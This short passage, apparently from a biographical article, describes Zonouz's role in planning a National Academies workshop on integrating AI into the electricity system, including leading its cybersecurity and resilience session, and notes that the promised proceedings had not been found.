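Zonouz helped plan a public workshop on these questions, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine scheduled for 26 and 27 October 2026. The programme in the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026) included the role of people in testing and using AI, and ways to keep a grid that uses AI reliable and secure. Zonouz was to lead the session on cybersecurity and resilience. The National Academies planned to publish proceedings, according to their *Call for Posters Integration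 of AI in the Electricity System*, but a search found only announcements from before the event.
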